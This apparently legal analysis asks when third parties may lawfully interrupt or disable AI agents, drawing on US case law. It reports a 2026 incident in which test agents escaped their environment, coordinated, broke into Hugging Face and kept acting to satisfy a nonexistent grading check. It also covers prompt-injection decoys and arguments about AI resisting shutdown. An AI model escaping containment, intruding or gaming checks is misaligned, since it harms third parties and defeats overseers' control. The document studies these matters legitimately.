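# When third parties may lawfully interrupt or disable an autonomous AI agent

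## Background: agents on other people's systems and the ways to stop them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools, accounts and networks with little human supervision. Agents often work on computers whose owners never agreed to deal with them. They read websites, fill in forms and call other firms' services, and some have broken into systems. An owner who wants to stop such an agent must rely on law that mostly predates the technology: common-law rules on trespass, damage to goods and emergencies, and statutes against computer intrusion. Most of the relevant law comes from the United States, though English and German law define some of the limits more clearly. No court appears to have decided whether a person who disables an AI agent can plead defence of property or necessity, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy from older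 cases.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face's partly AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff shut it down. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, they closed the entry paths, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected passwords and keys, and told the police. They reconstructed the attack with an AI model on their own equipment because commercial models had refused the work.

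The staff did all this without knowing whose agents they were facing. The disclosure described an autonomous agent system whose underlying model was unknown, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* still gave no attribution the following week.

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to investigate unusual activity on their own network. The next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised from this reply that the two incidents were one, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with their usual safeguards deliberately reduced, in an environment that should have kept them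 off the internet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that outside investigators later counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages against OpenAI's intentions, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Several facts about how dangerous the agents were emerged only afterwards. The only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. In Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), one of the engineers who wrote the technical account said that the agents sent destructive commands to cloud services only in a mode that simulates the result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that most of the agents already had the answers they needed and carried on to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grading software did not contain. The responders knew none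 of this when they saw stolen credentials and an intruder spreading from one cluster of machines to the next. A legal rule that judges them by what they saw may treat them very differently from one that judges them by what turned out to be true.

Similar intrusions have occurred elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had breached another company. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face may therefore be an unusually favourable example, because it had the skill to detect the agents and the staff to remove them.

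### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or delete a file on its own. Perez emphasizes that a model told to send an email produces a request, which a separate program with access to the email account carries out. The program then reports the result to the model and collects the next request, repeating this until the task ends. To act on other people's services, the program needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account. It also needs a server to run on. The model usually runs on different servers that belong to a different firm.

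The division has commercial causes. Few companies can afford to train and run a large model, so the companies that can afford it sell access over the internet, while businesses that build agents tend to rent their computers from a cloud provider. Suppose a retailer sets up an agent to compare suppliers' prices and place orders for its purchasing manager. The developer is the company that made the model. The retailer is the operator, because it runs the agent, and the manager is the user, the person who instructs the agent and for whom it acts. The cloud provider is a host, a firm that contracts to provide the servers, network or model service the agent runs on. If the agent's requests severely slow a supplier's website, that supplier is a third party. It may have no contract with any of the others and no way to find out who they are.

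OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents worked from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left exposed to the internet, not from OpenAI's machines. They used accounts on four outside services in all. According to Forlini, Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was not breached. The nearest source of the attack that Hugging Face could see was therefore a computer controlled by a customer whose only fault was poor security, and striking back at it would have hit that customer.

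The same division makes most stops incomplete. An agent's program is ordinary software, and Perez observes that revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it whatever the model produces. But Perez counts at least six places where a halt is possible, and a halt at one can leave the activity running at the others. Messages already sent and orders already placed remain in any case. For example, after Hugging Face shut out the July agents, they spent 13 to 19 July on OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster there, according to OpenAI, which began ending the test runs only on 19 July. A third party can therefore usually protect its own machines but can seldom switch the agent off.

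### The range of stops

Here, a stop is any act that prevents, slows, confines or ends an agent's activity. The table lists stops from mildest to most severe.

| Stop | What the stopper does | Whose system changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access | Blocks the agent's account or network address, or leaves its requests unanswered | The stopper's |
| Slowing | Caps the number of requests the agent can make in a given time | The stopper's |
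| Confining | Diverts the agent into a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what its actions can reach | The stopper's |
| Revoking credentials | Cancels passwords or keys that the stopper issued and the agent is using | The stopper's |
| Ending a process | Shuts down a program that the agent has started on the stopper's machine | The stopper's |
| Asking a host to act | Reports the agent to a firm it runs on and asks that firm to suspend it | The host's, if the host agrees |
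| Entering or damaging another's machine | Logs in to, alters or disables a computer that the stopper does not control | Someone else's |

Measures to stop an agent differ in where they make changes. An own-system measure happens entirely on equipment and accounts that the third party controls, while an outside measure enters or changes a computer that the third party does not control. A request to a host is neither kind of measure for the third party, who only sends a message. The host then decides whether to act on its own equipment, within its contract with the operator.

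The ranking is rough because it follows how far the stopper reaches into other people's property, which is a poor guide to the resulting harm. A hospital whose scheduling agent suddenly cannot reach a supplier may suffer more than a hobbyist whose test server shuts down. Revoking a credential shuts out its owner as well as the agent, and at Hugging Face the agents were using keys that its users had carelessly exposed. Ending a process can destroy unfinished work and the record of what the agent was doing.

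An operator can take own-system measures without knowing who or what it is stopping. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model uploaded a harmful software package to PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The registry's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. Nobody at PyPI had to establish that the uploader was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

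Other cases are harder to classify. During what it called its "counter-intervention", Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine the agents had used as a base, which made the reconstruction possible. In the summary that Schneier quotes, the company does not explain how its staff obtained the logs or whether Modal or its customer agreed. Retrieving them was cooperation between victims if Modal or its customer handed them over, but an outside measure if Hugging Face's staff took them without permission, even if the staff altered nothing.

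A third party can also stop an agent by sending it a message. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the name of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The stranger did not break through any technical barrier, yet the effect on the owner was about as severe as anything in the table's last row. It would be odd for the law to treat this as milder than a blocked connection just because the stranger typed a message.

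### Torts, crimes and privileges

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money and sometimes for a court order telling the wrongdoer to stop. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. One act can be both, so someone who deliberately wrecks a stranger's server may have to pay damages and may also face criminal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States statute against unauthorised access and damage to computers, creates criminal offences and also allows some victims to sue.

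A privilege is a legal justification that makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful. The two that matter most for agents are defence of property and necessity. Defence of property allows owners to use reasonable force against a person or thing that is wrongfully interfering with their property. Necessity allows a person to harm someone else's property to avert a greater harm, even if the owner did nothing wrong. For example, a passer-by may break down the door of an empty house to reach a fire that threatens the street.

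A defendant needs a privilege only if its act would otherwise be a wrong. A shopkeeper who keeps the door locked needs no legal excuse, because leaving a door locked is not a tort. A company that drops an agent's requests at the edge of its own network is ordinarily in much the same position. A defendant who pleads a privilege in practice accepts that it interfered with something belonging to another and takes on the burden of justifying it. A firm that answers every complaint about blocking by claiming self-defence therefore takes on that burden even when it could have argued that the blocking was not a wrong. A privilege that defeats a civil suit also does not necessarily answer a criminal charge for the same act.

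Public argument after July 2026 was mostly about whether OpenAI was guilty of a crime. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that led to an early conviction under the statute. Lawyers quoted in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) disagreed about the prospects of a case. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, noted that the statute refers to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally" and thought it a stretch to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that built it. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought that reckless testing might be enough to bring a case. Hugging Face's right to clear intruders off its own machines did not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI had committed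 a crime, and the company acted a week before it learned that OpenAI was involved.

### The developer's duty and the stranger's position

Most legislation about stopping AI addresses the people who make and run it. The European Union's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In the United States, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven.

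Even a complete set of such duties would not settle whether a third party may halt an agent. A rule that developers must be able to halt their agents does not give third parties a right to do so, and third parties keep any rights they have under the general law even where no such rule exists. According to Perez, Hugging Face relied on its own defences as a private firm, not on an AI statute.

Some older machines come with explicit rules about when a bystander may stop them. Anyone standing near an escalator may press its emergency button, and London's railway byelaws penalise only those who do so "without reasonable cause". The bystander has a means of stopping the machine, permission to use it and a standard by which others can judge the decision afterwards. With an AI agent, a bystander normally has none of these. Perez's review of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm found no stop by anyone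 in about four-fifths of them. This figure is at best a rough indication, because two language models classified the incidents and it covers stops by developers and authorities as well as by third parties. Where the system was an agent and a stop should have been possible, technical capacity was most often what was missing. For informational and economic harms, it was most often legal authority.

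### What a plea has to answer

Suppose that, during the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff had logged in to the machine that the agents were using as a base and shut it down. The Modal customer who rented the machine was running a legitimate program there, a test of AI hacking skills related to OpenAI's own test, and would have lost it. If the customer sued, the court would first have to decide whether shutting down someone else's machine was a legal wrong. If it was, Hugging Face would have to show that the threat gave it a privilege to act, even though the agents belonged to an unknown party and the computer to an innocent one. It would also have to explain why securing its own systems was not enough, and why the harm it caused was reasonable compared with the harm it feared. If its staff had misread the logs and shut down only the customer's program, the court would have to decide whether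 an honest and reasonable mistake excused the damage.

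## What legal wrong a stop can be, and why blocking on one's own system usually is not one

The Modal customer in that example would have a straightforward complaint that somebody had entered its computer and destroyed its work. The operator of a blocked agent usually has a much weaker complaint, that a website stopped responding to its agent's requests. The operator may have lost a lot of money, but losing money because of someone else's decision is not in itself a ground for suing them. The operator has to show that the loss fits a recognised legal claim and prove each element of that claim.

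| Claim | What the claimant must show | Stops that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Intentional interference with a movable thing in the claimant's possession, which damages it or prevents its use for a substantial time | Slowing, altering or crashing the operator's machine |
| Conversion | Control over the claimant's property so complete that the defendant ought to pay its full value | Wiping the operator's server; perhaps deleting the only copy of its files |
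| Computer misuse (CFAA) | Access to a computer without authorisation, or intentional damage to one through code or commands, and usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year | Logging in to the operator's machine; sending an agent commands that destroy data there |
| Breach of contract | A promise of access that the stopper broke | Blocking a paying customer's agent, or one that the site's own terms allow |
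| Interference with contract | A contract with someone else, which the defendant knew about and intentionally disrupted, causing loss | Any stop aimed at the operator's dealings with its customers |
| Unfair competition | In California, an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Blocking a rival's agents in order to take over its market |

Trespass, conversion and the computer-misuse statutes protect machines, programs and data. Blocking an agent on one's own system almost never violates them, because it leaves the operator's property alone. A blocked operator's best chance lies in the other claims, which protect business dealings, because a firm can damage those without touching the operator's property.

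### Why a refusal takes nothing from the operator

An agent uses a website by sending requests to the site's server, which must do some work to answer each one. The agent's operator owns or rents the machine that sends the requests, but has no property in the site's server, its processing time or any reply the server has not yet produced. Opening a site to everyone does not change this. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, Judge Berzon (2022), writing for the federal appeals court that covers California, cites a 2000 ruling that eBay's servers were private property even though anyone could visit the site. Courts have not doubted who owns the server, though they have disagreed about when a bot's visit becomes a trespass.

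When the site ignores a request, the operator's property is unchanged. The program is still running, its files are intact, and it can try another site. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court found no trespass even where unwanted emails reached a company's computers, because the emails neither damaged nor disrupted the computers. Withholding a reply interferes with the operator's machine even less. Conversion requires taking control of the operator's property, which no one has done here.

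The CFAA does not help the operator either, because a site is authorised to change its own server's settings. The statute's civil remedy also requires what the Supreme Court has called "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and a missing reply does not cause that kind of harm.

The argument also assumes that the site had no duty to answer. Tort law does not generally oblige people to supply services to strangers, even when a refusal causes losses and the reason is petty. Even the hospital whose scheduling agent cannot reach a supplier has no claim unless the supplier had promised access or a statute required it. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because contracts, competition law and data-access statutes sometimes create such duties.

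Where the site owes no duty, it does not need a privilege to block the agent. It does not have to show that the agent was dangerous, that it identified the agent correctly or that a milder response would have failed. If it blocks a customer by mistake, it may lose that customer's business, but it owes no compensation.

Users have a slightly stronger legal claim than operators, because a user often has an account and files on the site. An email provider that closes the whole account to stop an agent also locks the user out of old messages, and may breach its contract by doing so. Ending the agent's session while leaving the user's own login alone carries much less legal risk.

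### Slowing, confining and misleading an agent

Slowing an agent amounts to refusing some of its requests, so a site that may refuse every request may also slow the agent. LinkedIn, for example, has a system that slows or blocks traffic from suspicious addresses. According to Berzon's opinion, which relies on facts from 2018 and earlier, LinkedIn blocked about 95 million automated attempts a day.

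A harder case is a "tarpit", a server that replies extremely slowly to keep the agent's connection open and use up the operator's resources. The operator could claim that this interferes with its machine, but the claim looks weak unless the site sends traffic designed to crash the program. The program stays connected only because somebody set it to wait, and it can disconnect at any time.

A sandbox is legally still the stopper's own machine, though using one seems more aggressive because the agent keeps working without any sign that it has been diverted. The tort of false imprisonment protects people, not software, and the operator's program can still disconnect. Similarly, Fagan (2026) says in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that the owner of a private server hosting a malicious AI can switch off the machine, remove its drives or restrict access, even if the AI's code is encrypted.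 The larger risk comes from what an agent in a sandbox may reveal, such as its operator's passwords. Using one to log in to the operator's account would go beyond the stopper's own system and would probably be a crime.

Decoys range from harmless to destructive. In 2025, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, introduced a tool that leads unwanted crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. The pages are meant to be factually accurate but irrelevant to the site, so the crawler's operator loses only time and computing power.

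Serving an agent false content carries more risk, because the agent's operator might sue for misrepresentation. The operator would have to show that it relied on the content and was justified in doing so. This would be hard if the agent was a scraper that entered despite an express ban. But if a shop welcomes shopping agents and shows them a false price, an operator might be able to show justified reliance, and the shop's customer would have an ordinary complaint about deceptive trading.

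Decoys that contain commands carry the most legal risk. Suppose a site's owner hides text on a page telling any visiting agent to erase its own disk. The CFAA covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes unauthorised damage to another's computer. The text was on the owner's server, but the damage happened on the operator's. The owner could reply that they only published some words, and that the operator chose to run a program that follows strangers' instructions. No court appears to have ruled on this argument. It seems weak if the text's only purpose is destruction, and much stronger if the text merely tells the agent to leave.

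### Files that an agent leaves behind

Agents often write files to the machines they use, and the owner of a disk does not necessarily own the files on it. New York's highest court considered a similar problem in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), where an insurer took back a leased computer system from a former salesman and cut him off from customer records and personal emails. The court held that electronic records can be the subject of conversion just as paper ones can. English law is narrower. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords confined conversion to tangible things. A 2025 statute confirmed that digital things can attract property rights but left the courts to work out the remedies.

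Unlike an agent that breaks in, the salesman had permission to keep his records on the insurer's system. A court would be very unlikely to order Hugging Face to pay for removing the intruder's tools. A system owner's position is weaker if the files are a legitimate user's unfinished work, or data that the agent took from another victim. Deleting the only copy deprives somebody of it completely, but the owner can avoid this by moving a copy into secure storage before cleaning the live system.

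Keeping a copy also protects whoever stops the agent in any later lawsuit. In its litigation with LinkedIn, the analytics company hiQ Labs lost relevant data because it could no longer pay its cloud providers. *hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge thought this was negligent rather than deliberate, but still decided to let the jury hold the loss against hiQ. A company that wipes an agent's files when it expects a lawsuit runs the same risk.

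### Blocking a competitor: *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

That litigation is also the main reason to doubt that a site's operator may always refuse to answer requests. From 2012 hiQ used bots to collect public LinkedIn profiles and built a business on them. One product predicted which employees were likely to leave, and another summarised a workforce's skills. LinkedIn's User Agreement prohibited automated collection, yet LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015. On 23 May 2017 LinkedIn wrote to hiQ, demanding that it stop and announcing technical measures to keep it out, and hiQ sued.

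In August 2017 Judge Edward Chen granted hiQ a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. LinkedIn had to withdraw the letter, remove its technical barriers to hiQ's use of public profiles and put up no new ones. The appeals court upheld the order in September 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and asked the appeals court to reconsider it in light of a new ruling on the CFAA. The appeals court upheld the injunction again in April 2022.

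Berzon's opinion rests on interference with contract. hiQ had contracts with eBay, Capital One and GoDaddy. LinkedIn knew about them, and its letter and selective blocking could well count as intentional disruption. Without the data, hiQ probably could not deliver what it had sold. LinkedIn did not specifically challenge any of this, but argued that it had a legitimate business purpose, which it had to prove under California law.

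The court was sceptical. California accepts advertising, price-cutting and hiring away a rival's staff as ordinary trade practices even when they disrupt contracts, but the court thought selectively blocking one company was different. LinkedIn was preparing a product similar to hiQ's. It did not own its members' data, and its members could expect little privacy for profiles they had made public. LinkedIn also argued that hiQ's visits after the letter violated the CFAA, but the court doubted that the statute applies to pages anyone can view without a password.

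The court required LinkedIn to admit hiQ's bots to its servers even though LinkedIn's blocking had not touched anything belonging to hiQ. This counts against the general argument, but the court did not find LinkedIn liable. hiQ had to raise only "serious questions" about the merits of its claim, because it was likely to go out of business without the order and the balance of hardship therefore strongly favoured it. The order also left LinkedIn free to use "technological self-help" against harmful intrusions and attacks.

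Intentional interference with a contract requires knowledge of the contract, which narrows the danger further. In a later order in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (N.D. Cal. 2022), Judge Chen noted that LinkedIn's general defences worked without regard to who was scraping. In the spring of 2017, before the letter, they were already stopping at least 99% of hiQ's attempts. A filter like that cannot easily amount to interference, because the people who run it do not know that the contract exists. The difficulty began when LinkedIn singled out hiQ, whose business it understood. An operator can try to create the same difficulty for any site by writing to complain and naming the operator's customers, as hiQ did in its reply to the letter. The site should then be ready to give a reason for the block, and security will usually be a better reason than competition.

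In September 2020 Judge Chen allowed hiQ's interference claims to continue because the alleged scheme centred on conduct such as blocking, not merely on legal threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Must Face Competition Suit by ‘People Analytics’ Rival* (2020). The rest of the case went badly for hiQ, which had been dormant since 2019. In August 2022 he dissolved the injunction because hiQ no longer had a business to protect.

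By then the evidence had damaged both sides. hiQ had been working around LinkedIn's defences since 2014. When LinkedIn restricted the accounts of hiQ's online contractors, hiQ told the contractors to create fake ones. A LinkedIn marketing director had described herself as "a big fan of making my job easier by knocking out the competition".

In November 2022 Judge Chen ruled that LinkedIn's User Agreement clearly prohibited hiQ's scraping. Eric Goldman's blog called the result a devastating loss for hiQ, while Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, described a mixed decision. Both descriptions are fair. hiQ could still argue to a jury that LinkedIn had waived its rights or led hiQ to rely on its tolerance, and ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) explains that the judge found hiQ liable for breach only in connection with its contractors.

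hiQ's own claims for interference and unfair competition failed for an unexpected reason. California protects people from liability for communications connected with litigation, and the judge applied that protection to LinkedIn's conduct before the lawsuit. He therefore never decided whether the blocking was lawful. The result is also hard to square with his 2020 ruling, which had treated the blocking as separate from the legal threats. It gives little help to a company that blocks a competitor without sending a lawyer's letter first.

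The parties settled in December 2022. Under hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, liability for trespass to chattels, and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and had to delete its code and data. According to ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022), such concessions set no precedent. The 2022 appeal decision therefore remains useful to a competitor that can show a targeted block and existing contracts, but it offers very little to the operator of an agent blocked by an ordinary security filter.

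### When a site must let an agent in

A site's duty not to block most often comes from its own promise. A company that sells access to its data through a programming interface breaks its contract if it cuts off a paying customer without grounds that the contract allows. Free sites promise much less, and many prohibit bots outright. Closing a user's account can still weaken a site's ability to enforce its terms against that user. Berzon observed that LinkedIn, after ending hiQ's status as a user, failed to explain how it could still enforce the User Agreement against hiQ.

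American competition law adds few grounds for challenging a block. Even a monopolist may usually choose its business partners, and the Supreme Court stressed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that exceptions are rare. Judge Chen dismissed hiQ's antitrust claims because hiQ had not alleged anticompetitive conduct. He gave hiQ a chance to argue that LinkedIn controlled a facility essential to its rivals, but hiQ did not do so. Perplexity, which makes a shopping agent, has also accused Amazon of suppressing a competing product. A judge still ordered the agent off Amazon in March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* reports that the appeals court has suspended that order during the appeal.

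European law goes further. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users, and anyone they authorise, continuous access to the users' own data. The European Commission brought LinkedIn under the Act in 2023. A LinkedIn member in Europe could therefore authorise a service to collect that member's data, but not the strangers' profiles that hiQ wanted.

Banks have a stricter duty under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive. A bank must admit a licensed service that a customer has authorised to read their account or make payments, even without a contract with that service. The bank may refuse only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. If such a service uses an agent, the bank must therefore justify a block that an ordinary website could impose without explanation.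 The rule does not protect an agent whose operator has no licence.

### Agents that nobody claims

All of these claims need a claimant, and some agents may have no owner anyone can find. Fagan imagines programs that earn money and pay for their own servers after their creators have lost track of them. Others might come from existing programs without human instruction, or from people who conceal their connection to avoid tax and liability. If such an agent really has no owner, disabling it invades nobody's interest in the agent, though it may still invade the interest of whoever owns the computer it runs on.

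Failing to find an owner does not prove that none exists, as Hugging Face learned when OpenAI came forward. The law generally looks for evidence that an owner meant to give up property before treating it as abandoned, and losing control of it is not enough. Fagan compares a missing AI to a captured wild animal that escapes, which its captor continues to own only if he recovers it fairly soon. On that view, a company that destroys an unknown agent within hours cannot assume that nobody will ever claim it.

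Fagan proposes that existing property rules should decide who owns such systems. If a program created by a company's AI can be traced to the company, the company should own it, much as the owner of a cow owns the calf. If the program can't be traced and sits on a server that only one firm uses, that firm should own it. On a large cloud service, ownership should go to whoever first gains decrypted access. Fagan defends these rules on economic grounds, because an owner has an incentive to look after the system and the state can hold an owner responsible for taxes and damage. No court has adopted these proposals, and Fagan accepts that the CFAA would need amending before people could lawfully break into accounts to capture ownerless AI.

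Under the proposal, a company that finds an unknown agent on its own server would own the agent and could do as it liked with it. But the company might also become responsible for what the agent did next, which would encourage it to delete the agent immediately and lose the evidence. Fagan's discussion of lost property suggests a way to avoid this. A restaurant that finds a customer's wallet holds it for a time before it can become the owner, and the law could treat a quarantined agent in the same way.

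### If agents could own property and sue

At present an agent cannot bring any of these claims itself. Fagan calls the idea of an AI suing its creator for conversion "fanciful". In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving some of the legal rights that companies already have to future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Companies will want to switch off or reprogram any such system whose goals differ from theirs, so the system has a reason to resist and people have a reason to disable it first. They argue that rights to make contracts, hold property and bring basic tort claims would give both sides more to gain from trade than from conflict.

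These rights would make little difference to an ordinary block, because people and companies already have them and still cannot force a website to respond to their requests. An AI with these rights could, however, enforce a promise of access made to it, or sue a site operator that knowingly disrupted its contracts with customers. If a third party deleted its files, it could sue in its own name.

The larger change would concern shutdown. An AI that owned the server it ran on would have much of the protection that a right not to be shut down would give it, because a stranger who disabled the server would be damaging the AI's property and would need a privilege to do so. Salib and Goldstein reject a bare right not to be shut down as a way to keep the peace, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful.

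In return, third parties could sue an AI that had harmed them and collect from its assets. Salib and Goldstein expect the risk of losing those assets to deter bad behaviour. A serious objection in Fagan's work is that an AI with legal rights could create other AIs that nobody could trace to it, let them do the harmful work and secretly collect the proceeds. The victim of an intrusion would then have no one to sue, while the AI responsible kept its wealth and its right to sue anyone who damaged its property. Deterrence would fail where third parties most needed it, unless the law also provided a way to connect such agents to whoever profits from them.

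## When an agent counts as an intruder

A firm that goes beyond blocking an agent on its own system, for example by crashing the program on the operator's machine, will probably plead defence of property. That privilege covers only responses to wrongful interference. A shopkeeper may push a burglar out of the stockroom, but not a customer who came in through the open front door, at least until the customer refuses to leave. An agent on a website can resemble either. American courts mainly use two bodies of law to decide which it resembles: trespass to chattels, which protects computers as physical objects, and the CFAA, which prohibits access without authorisation.

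### Server load and harmless contact

In the late 1990s, a company called Bidder's Edge let shoppers search many online auctions at once. Its software queried eBay up to 100,000 times a day, a little more than once a second. eBay had a notice on its site telling automated visitors to keep out. It complained to Bidder's Edge and blocked 169 of the network addresses the company was using, but Bidder's Edge continued through others.

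In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Judge Ronald Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop sending automated queries to eBay's site. The queries made up at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, and eBay did not claim any physical damage. Whyte reasoned that Bidder's Edge had still used some of eBay's capacity, and that if he allowed this, other companies might do the same until they overloaded eBay's servers.

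*Intel v. Hamidi* made such claims harder to win in California. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees, and switched computers to get around its filters. By four votes to three, the state's Supreme Court required actual or threatened harm to the working of the computers themselves. Employees' time reading the emails did not count, and neither did Intel's efforts to block them. The majority read Whyte's ruling as a case about threatened overload and did not reject it.

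A shopping agent that opens a few dozen pages falls far short of this standard, but a faulty agent that repeats the same request thousands of times a minute could easily meet it. The question is harder when a site slows down because many people have each sent an agent and no agent does noticeable harm alone. Whyte was willing to count the harm that imitators might cause, and a court that followed him could treat each agent as part of the overload. After *Hamidi*, the site would at least need evidence that its computers were impaired or soon would be.

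An owner who loses such a lawsuit still does not have to put up with the visitor. To explain why Intel had no claim, the majority relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Under the Restatement, a landowner can sue over a harmless trespass but an owner of goods cannot, because the privilege to use reasonable force against "even harmless interference" already gives the owner of goods sufficient protection. In one of its examples, a child climbs onto a large dog and pulls its ears without hurting it. The dog's owner cannot sue but may lift the child off.

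This asymmetry matters because most unwanted agents do no measurable harm to a server. If courts apply it fully to computers, a site that resists a crawler has to show only that the crawler was using its server without permission, not that it slowed the server down.

But the majority used the rule to explain why Intel could not sue, and did not decide what Intel could have done to Hamidi's computers. The rule also concerns an owner's possession of their own goods, so it supports removing an agent from one's own server much better than attacking the machine that sent it. Any force must be reasonable, and harmless contact will not justify much force.

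### Access without authorisation

The CFAA can apply to an agent that does no damage. One of the Act's main offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The cost of responding to the intrusion can count towards the loss that a private claimant must show. Congress never defined "without authorization", so courts have had to decide who gives authorisation and how they can withdraw it.

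*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the case that most closely resembles today's agents. Power's website gathered users' social-media accounts in one place, using passwords they supplied. In December 2008, Power ran a promotion that caused messages to go out to users' friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses.

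The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that users' permission was enough at first. It held that once Facebook expressly withdrew its own permission, Power was accessing Facebook's computers without authorisation. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may ban that person even if the friend still consents. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the statute.

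The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules but not the CFAA, because the statute does not cover looking up information one is entitled to access, even for a bad reason. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier can deny access or whether a contract or policy can too.

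An agent that logs in with its user's password falls between these two decisions, because the password gives it access but the site has forbidden it by letter to enter. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity seemed likely to show whether the password or the letter mattered more.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks such as finding and buying a product on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go and what to click. The browser then makes the requests to Amazon.

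Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon's complaint, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued on 4 November. In the complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder that used "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

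On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) identifies the central question as whether the user's consent was sufficient, and Chesney agreed with Amazon that it was not. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and to destroy the data they had collected. She refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's possible losses, as Perplexity had requested, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold just before it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

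On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. This was the first federal appeals decision on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Milan Smith's opinion held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon's claim failed before the court reached the question of whose permission counted.

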